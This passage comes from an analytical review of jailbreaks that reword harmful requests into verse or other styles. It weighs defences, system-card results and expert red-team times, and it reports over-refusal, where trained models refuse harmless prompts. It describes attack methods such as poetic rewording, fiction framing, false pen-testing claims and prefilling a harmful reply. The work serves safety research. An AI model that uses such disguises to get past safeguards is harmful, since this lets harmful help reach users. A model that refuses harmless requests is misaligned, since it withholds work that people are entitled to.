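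The second row is closest to the question of style. The program attacked each trained model directly, rewriting each request until the model answered or the attempts ran out, so the training had to withstand wording that adapted to it. The safety examples were harmful requests paired with refusals, not prompts produced by the six methods, which makes the result better evidence of generalisation than a test on familiar formats. But such a program can change the story and apparent purpose of a request along with its style, and Coalson and Hong did not measure these separately. One weakness also remained, in that Gemma 2 9B still gave harmful answers to 21.5% of requests in a format that rearranged the text, down from 82%.

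Recovery training did worse than the original study suggests. It had almost no effect on Gemma 2 9B, which accounts for much of the method's high average attack success rate. It also made three of the other models refuse many more harmless questions that look harmful. The Llama 2 model answered 72% of these questions before the training and 30% afterwards, while Llama 3 went from 98% to 26%. This change barely showed up on ordinary instructions, so a test on them is a poor measure of over-refusal.

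The fail-closed models also refuse more harmless questions, although the increase is smaller than with Qi and colleagues' recipe. Coalson and Hong give an average compliance rate of 88.5% on harmless prompts, but this figure combines ordinary instructions with questions that only look harmful. On those questions alone, compliance fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. The test used only 50 questions from the XSTest collection, and the training had included 200 others from the same collection. Qi and colleagues' recipe included no such examples, so the comparison somewhat favours the fail-closed method. Harmless questions unlike those in the training data would be a harder test.

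Adding refusal features also helps less if they all depend on the model first recognising harm. Suppose a model has five refusal features and a jailbreak suppresses each one 30% of the time, independently of the others. All five fail together only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. But if all five depend on recognising harm, and a poem prevents this 20% of the time, the overall failure rate is just over 20%, and adding more features cannot bring it below 20%. The method strengthens the link between recognition and refusal, and its success against rewritten requests suggests that the failure was often in this link.

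### Reasons instead of stock refusals

The uniform openings that Gu and colleagues counted may also encourage models to rely on surface cues. If nearly every refusal in the training data starts with the same words, a model can reduce its loss by learning which requests are answered with those words, and an alarming term is an easy signal. The planted-keyword experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* showed that training can create such a shortcut. The paper tested this more generally by changing only the answers in the training data.

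The researchers split each refusal into a statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reasons for it. They then trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, keeping the requests the same and varying how the answers to the harmful ones were built. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that each version answered was:

| Training answers to harmful requests | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
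|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons, then statement | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

The harmless XSTest questions all resemble harmful ones. Dropping the stock statement nearly doubled the share that the model answered, from 39% to 71%, and moving the statement to the end raised it to 60%. Harmful answers rose slightly on one of the two harmful collections. Mistral 7B changed similarly. It answered 75% of the XSTest questions instead of 49%, but its harmful answers rose from 1% to 4% on one collection and from 0% to 6% on the other.

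A fixed opening seems to cause over-refusal even if it has no words of refusal such as "sorry" or "can't". When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons instead of a refusal, the model answered only 44% of the XSTest questions, not much better than with the original statement. When they used 15 differently worded refusal statements in place of one, it answered 55%. Presumably, a fixed opening gives the model one repeated string to associate with the cues in harmful requests.

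Another test measured which words in a harmless question affected the model most. The researchers removed words, measured the change in the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, and sorted the influential words by hand. In 78 of 79 XSTest questions, the model trained on reasons alone depended on words that carried the question's meaning. The model trained with the statement included did so in only 7, and in 48 it depended on a risky-looking word. Sorting by hand involves judgement, but the gap is very large.

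So this training reduced reliance on surface cues in the request, at least for harmless questions. If the same cues also explained why reworded harmful requests get through, the training should have reduced those failures too, but they barely changed. On four collections of jailbreak-style requests, the average share of harmful answers for Llama 3.1 was 20% with reasons alone and 21% with the statement included. For Mistral, the figures were 15% and 16%. The collections mix many kinds of jailbreak, which could hide an improvement on some of them. Still, the simple version of the shortcut account, in which one rule causes both errors, predicts an overall improvement.

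Correcting the two errors may require different examples. The model must give an alarming word less weight to answer a harmless question that contains it, but to recognise a harmful request without alarming words it must find other evidence of harm, and the 256 training requests added no such evidence. Mismatched generalisation predicts the same result, because the new answers added no new styles of request. The style-matched refusals in *When Style Breaks Safety* did add new styles, and they lowered the attack success rate.

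### Assessing the request before answering

Reasoning before answering might help a model work out what a poem asks for. In December 2024 OpenAI presented deliberative alignment, a training method for its o-series models that relies on such reasoning. A model first reads the company's written safety policy, reasons about how it applies to a request, and then answers. Developers then train the model on the request, reasoning and answer without the policy in the prompt, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a judge that can read the policy scores the model's answers. OpenAI reported that the method made models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests, and that it generalised better to situations outside the training data.

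Later results are mixed on that last claim. OpenAI's models resisted the converted poems better than most companies' models did, but GPT-5 Nano, the most resistant of them, did much worse on the folktales. Neither study isolated the effect of the reasoning. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one with the policy reasoning and one without, and send both the same requests in prose and verse.

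The closest experiment of this kind concerns harmful requests that a user spreads over several messages. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model begin every turn by assessing what the user really wants and whether it could cause harm, then write a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. The model had no written policy to reason about beyond this short instruction. The researchers accept that the first part of an output largely determines the rest, so they put the safety decision there.

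The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning on conversations they already knew to be harmful or harmless. In one version, the reward was 1 if the decision in the last turn was correct and a reply followed it, and 0 otherwise, so no judge was needed. Without the reply condition, a model could have received the full reward on harmful conversations by writing "refuse" and stopping. Half of the conversations were harmless, and the researchers matched them to the harmful ones in surface form and length, a sensible precaution against the models learning to use those features as shortcuts.

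The table gives results for this version. The safety figures are the percentage of harmful conversations that ended without a harmful reply:

| Model | Safe, average of five collections | Safe, human-written attacks | Harmless XSTest refused | Harmless XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| With the instruction only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
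| With instruction and training | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| With the instruction only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| With instruction and training | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Telling a model to assess the request helped somewhat, and training helped much more. Safety rose on all three of the five collections that used attack methods absent from the training. The human-written attacks, which were among these, remained the hardest, with about 41% still succeeding against Llama and 25% against Qwen. These three collections tested unfamiliar ways of spreading a request over a conversation, but the study did not isolate an unfamiliar style such as verse.

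After training, the models refused more than half of the prompts in XSB, a set of harmless prompts written to test for over-refusal. Qwen's refusal rate on it more than tripled. Ma and colleagues describe the rise in over-refusal as modest, which is hard to accept for XSB. A second version of the training used a judge and allowed a third decision, to redirect the user safely. Compared with the first version, it gave Qwen a lower refusal rate on XSB (42.6%) but also lower average safety (87.6%). It made Llama safer than the first version did, with about the same over-refusal.

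To find where the training had its effect, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the models with and without this training, giving both the same instruction. The divergence was spread over the part of the output where the assessment normally appears, peaked near where the decision usually comes, and then faded. But they measured it on a reply from the original model that contained no assessment or decision, so the match in position is only indirect evidence.

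The researchers learned more by changing the model's decision. When they forced the untrained models to write "refuse", every reply was safe. When they forced "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones remained far safer. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the label. The researchers also forced a refusal and then inserted the opening of a harmful reply. A few tokens of it undid most of the protection in the untrained models. Training made the Llama model considerably more resistant to this but gave Qwen little extra protection, so a model trained to decide well can still have the old weakness.

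The researchers also trained Llama models with one part of the format missing. Without the decision line, safety fell on every collection, and on the human-written attacks it fell below the original model's, even though this version still assessed the user's intent. Leaving out the assessment reduced safety much less. This counts against the idea that writing about intent is what protects a model. A model may describe a suspicious request accurately and still help, which is another example of the gap between recognition and refusal. These assessments were short, though, and longer reasoning about a detailed policy might protect a model better.

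### Rewriting the request in neutral prose

If style is the problem, one could also remove it before the model reads the request. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tested this on 16 models. They took 512 harmful prompts from three collections and had GPT-4.1 reword them in eleven emotional or social tones, such as politeness. Then they had GPT-4.1 restate the reworded prompts in neutral language and gave the results to the same models. Averaging over the models gives these attack success rates:

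| Collection | Original wording | Reworded | Reworded, then neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

On the first two collections, neutralising the prompts brought the rates most of the way back to their starting levels. Panda and Rai regard the reductions as causal evidence that style itself accounts for much of the effect. The experiment is suited to testing this because it adds a style and then removes it.

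The paper also gives a separate rate for each tone, and these average only about 5%, 7% and 11% on the three collections, no higher than the rates for the original wording. The table's much higher rates for reworded prompts therefore appear to count a prompt as successful if any of its eleven versions got a harmful answer. If so, part of the rise comes from having eleven tries instead of one. Neutralising the versions would also make them more alike, giving a model fewer distinct chances to fail.

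In the JailbreakHub row, neutralising brought the rate far below that of the original prompts, so GPT-4.1 must have removed more than the tone it had added. The collection consists of jailbreaks that people had actually used, and the rewriting may have removed their existing tricks, which would support its use as a defence. But it may also have softened or dropped the harmful request itself. Someone would have to read the neutral versions to check whether each one still contains the same harmful request.

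GPT-4.1 wrote the reworded prompts, neutralised them, and judged the answers. Two people checked its verdicts on 400 answers to prompts in their original wording and mostly agreed with them. They would not have seen any extra errors it made on answers to emotional prompts.

The experiment does not settle which theory is right, because any of them could explain why restating a request neutrally brings refusals back. Poor comprehension is the least likely explanation, since the tones in this study did not hide the subject of a request. An experimenter could distinguish between the remaining theories by making the tone neutral without changing the vocabulary.

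The method's main advantage against new styles is that it needs no safety training in them, but the rewriting model does have to understand them. GPT-4.1 had produced these tones itself, so it might have found them unusually easy to undo. A poem that disguises its subject would be harder, because a model that reads it literally could turn it into harmless prose about the imagery and pass that on. An attacker who knows about the rewriting could also write prompts to get past it, and Panda and Rai say they did not address attackers who adapt.

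Neutralising every message would also harm ordinary use. Someone who wants comments on a sonnet needs the chatbot to receive it unchanged, and a frightened person may need an answer that takes the fear into account. An operator could avoid this by giving the neutral version only to a safety check and the original to the chatbot. The check would then work on the kind of prose for which developers have the most safety data. However, each message would need an extra call to a language model, and a mistake in the rewriting would still affect the verdict.

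## Evidence from deployed systems

In a commercial chatbot, the model's trained refusal is only one safeguard. The company may also run classifiers on requests and answers, add safety instructions to every conversation (the system prompt), and close accounts that look suspicious. A poem that gets past the model's refusal training can still be stopped by any of these, but the poetry study did not measure how often that happens.

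### What the companies said

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, responded publicly to the poetry study. According to the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta, she said the company was taking a systematic, multi-layered approach to updating its safeguards so that they would detect harmful intent behind artistic language. In that account, King neither disputed the result nor said how many of the unsafe answers another layer would have stopped. Google's researchers have described one layer, a set of probes for cyberattack requests, but it would not help against a poem about stalking.

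Speaking about jailbreaks more generally, Anthropic spokesperson Paruul Maheshwary told reporters that Claude has many layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others", according to an article The Indian Express carried in May 2026. This is true only to the extent that the layers fail on different requests, but guard models tend to flag the same requests that the answering model already refuses.

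The article also quoted two researchers. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who runs the security company Gray Swan AI, said that determined people can bypass guardrails, sometimes without significant effort. Bisconti said that poetry was just one example and that nearly any change of style could work. His lab's later benchmark supports him on the range of styles, although some models resisted them far better than others. (The article put the number of systems in the poetry study at 31. The study tested 25, and the later benchmark 31, so the reporters may have merged the two.)

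### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers several tests of disguised or difficult requests:

| Test | Contents | Who ran it | Separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Conversations representing hard cases from real use | OpenAI | Off |
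| Fixed jailbreak sets | Prompts by attacker models on biology, violence and hacking | OpenAI | Off |
| Multi-turn attacks | Attackers that adapt to the model's answers | OpenAI | Off |
| Automated searches | Old, altered and new jailbreaks on biology and hacking | OpenAI | On |
| BioTIER | Harmful and benign biology requests | SecureBio, a non-profit | On |
| Private red-teaming | Attacks by people and programs | Four outside companies | On |

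None of these results separates the effect of style from that of other methods. An attacker model may use verse, a false identity and a question split into parts in the same conversation.

The tests without classifiers measure how well trained refusal works alone. In its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests on hacking, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The older model was probably at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had instructed the attackers behind its fixed prompt sets to beat past GPT models. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts that beat the first. The first model will fail on every remaining prompt and the second will still fail on 10%, although the two are equally robust. Astra's own rate is therefore more informative than the gap between the models,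 particularly since half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

The multi-turn test uses a stricter measure that counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt. If each attack had an 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

For biology there are results from both OpenAI and an outside group:

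| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model alone: safe responses to severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI, model alone: safe responses to dual-use requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI, model alone: benign requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio, with safeguards: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio, with safeguards: benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

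OpenAI and SecureBio used different requests and different standards, so the gap between 82.9% and 99.8% does not show that the safeguards made Astra worse. OpenAI counted any response that its policies allow as safe, while SecureBio counted refusals, including replies that gave no real answer. SecureBio had also noted, when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, that responses other than refusals vary in how much risk they carry. The figure differed by 17 points depending on the test, which is a good reason to be wary of a single safety score from a developer.

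OpenAI and SecureBio both found that Astra refuses more harmless biology requests than its predecessor. The rate rose from 1.1% to 2.2% on OpenAI's test and from 1% to 4.7% on SecureBio's. Astra may therefore have become stricter as well as, or instead of, better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. One way to check is to divide the odds of refusing a harmful request by the odds of refusing a harmless one. On SecureBio's figures this ratio fell from about 190 to about 100, which suggests greater strictness. A similar calculation on OpenAI's figures gives a more than tenfold rise, which suggests better discrimination. It is hard to say how much of these changes is due to chance without knowing the number of requests in each test.

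The four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though OpenAI told them which safeguard had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary users do not get. To meet the criteria, a jailbreak must unlock forbidden help, and OpenAI also considers how much it weakens the model's abilities, so lesser bypasses would not count. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with writing software exploits, and the company says it has since added protections against them. It expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them hard to find.

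### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) covers single harmful requests, benign requests on sensitive subjects and longer conversations. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and reports high rates of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. A few paragraphs of added text made the same model safer, so tests through the API alone may measure a weaker system than the one most people use.

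The card's claim about over-refusal seems to conflict with the independent results in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. In those results, Opus 5 often gave no answer to harmless requests that looked harmful, mainly because of the provider's classifier. A model may rarely refuse harmless requests even if the product built around it often blocks them.

According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, which summarised the card for its customers, Opus 5 is more susceptible to requests presented as fiction, role play or mock-ups. If the summary is accurate, this is closer to the poetry finding than anything in OpenAI's results. But fiction gives a request an innocent purpose as well as a style. The second-hand description also doesn't show how large the effect is.

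Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Fable has stricter safeguards for subjects such as biology and hacking. In Anthropic's standard harmful-request tests, Mythos responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though it rarely refused benign ones. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable, but accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless computer security work. Fable, the version sold to the public, therefore combines slightly weaker refusals with cautious classifiers. Outside subjects such as biology and hacking, its safety depends more on the refusals.

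Developers also keep replacing their tests, which makes progress hard to follow from one system card to the next. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks after its models neared the maximum score on older ones. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also added harder safeguard tests.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards by attacking them, often in partnership with the developers. Its staff measure how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that they found one in every system they tested. The time needed has risen sharply for some systems. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) added a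 newer figure, and Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave two more in a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*:

| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| First of two leading systems, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Second system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| One model in Davies's talk | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
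| Newest ChatGPT, May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |

The institute's often-repeated finding of a 40-fold rise comes from the first two rows, which compare only two systems. The first jailbreak was already public, while the experts had to invent the second, so part of the difference reflects whether a ready-made method existed. If someone published the second method and the developer did not fix it, the next attacker might need only minutes. The May 2026 figure is for another kind of misuse, so it is not evidence of whether the trend in biology continued.

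Davies's two figures make a better comparison because they come from the same model and differ only in subject. The UK AI Security Institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defences, and some monitoring models cover only one kind of misuse. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Like Wei and colleagues, the institute warns that greater capability can even reduce safety if the model understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitor does not. The institute reports no test of verse.

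These times don't show the effect of style alone, because experts combine methods and change them as they go. The Star, for example, describes the red team using an algorithm to send one system thousands of automated prompts. Still, the long times tentatively suggest that rewording a request is not enough to defeat the best biological safeguards. Rewording is easy and an obvious thing to try, so if it worked alone, an expert would be unlikely to need seven hours. It could much more easily have been enough to defeat the safeguards against other harms, which took ten minutes.

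### Whether criminals have used it

*AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classifies the poetry finding as an incident that "directly led to harm". But it describes the Icaro Lab tests, in which the harmful answers went to researchers, and it identifies no victim. The explanation for the label, which an AI system wrote, treats the production of harmful text as harm in itself. The entry records a research result and should not count towards estimates of real misuse.

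The Indian Express reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies, and that Anthropic discovered this by monitoring activity on its systems. The newspaper does not attribute the case to unusual style. It also describes how researchers at the security company LayerX got Claude to attack a network by falsely claiming, in a few sentences of ordinary prose, that they were testing the network's defences.

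None of these accounts documents a crime that depended on style alone. This is only weak evidence that no such crime has happened, because companies can't report requests that their monitors miss, and they rarely publish the prompts from cases they do detect. Criminals also don't need to disguise their requests if they use an open model, which anyone can download and modify to remove its refusals.

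### A weak model inside a strong product

A high attack success rate in the laboratory and a robust product are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 43% of harmful poems, the average in the poetry study, and that the poems cover 12 kinds of harm with 100 poems each. The company adds classifiers that stop 95% of unsafe answers, but only for two of the kinds, such as weapons and hacking:

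| | Two covered kinds | Ten other kinds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful poems | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Unsafe answers from the model | 86 | 430 | 516 (43%) |
| Unsafe answers that reach the user | 4 | 430 | 434 (36%) |

The product's failure rate is 2% for weapons or hacking but 36% across all 12 kinds, so whether a tester calls it robust or weak would depend on which kinds they use. Astra's misuse monitor is similarly limited, because its first stage checks only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or hacking. A reasoning model then judges the conversations it flags. The monitor also examines the answers, which may help with poems that the first stage misclassifies. OpenAI may have other protections for other subjects, and it keeps some details of its safeguards confidential to avoid helping attackers.

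Companies and laboratories also count different things as failure. OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help over many steps, so it is less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. It reviews accounts that keep asking for dangerous help and may restrict or ban them. A new style can disguise a single message, but a user who sends many suspicious poems still leaves a pattern. This argument works well for weapons but less well for harassment or private information, where one answer may be all the user wants.

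A developer could measure how style affects a product's safeguards by sending matched requests in prose and verse through the complete system and recording which layer stopped each one. OpenAI already gives outside testers this kind of feedback. The test would also need harmless poems to measure over-refusal.
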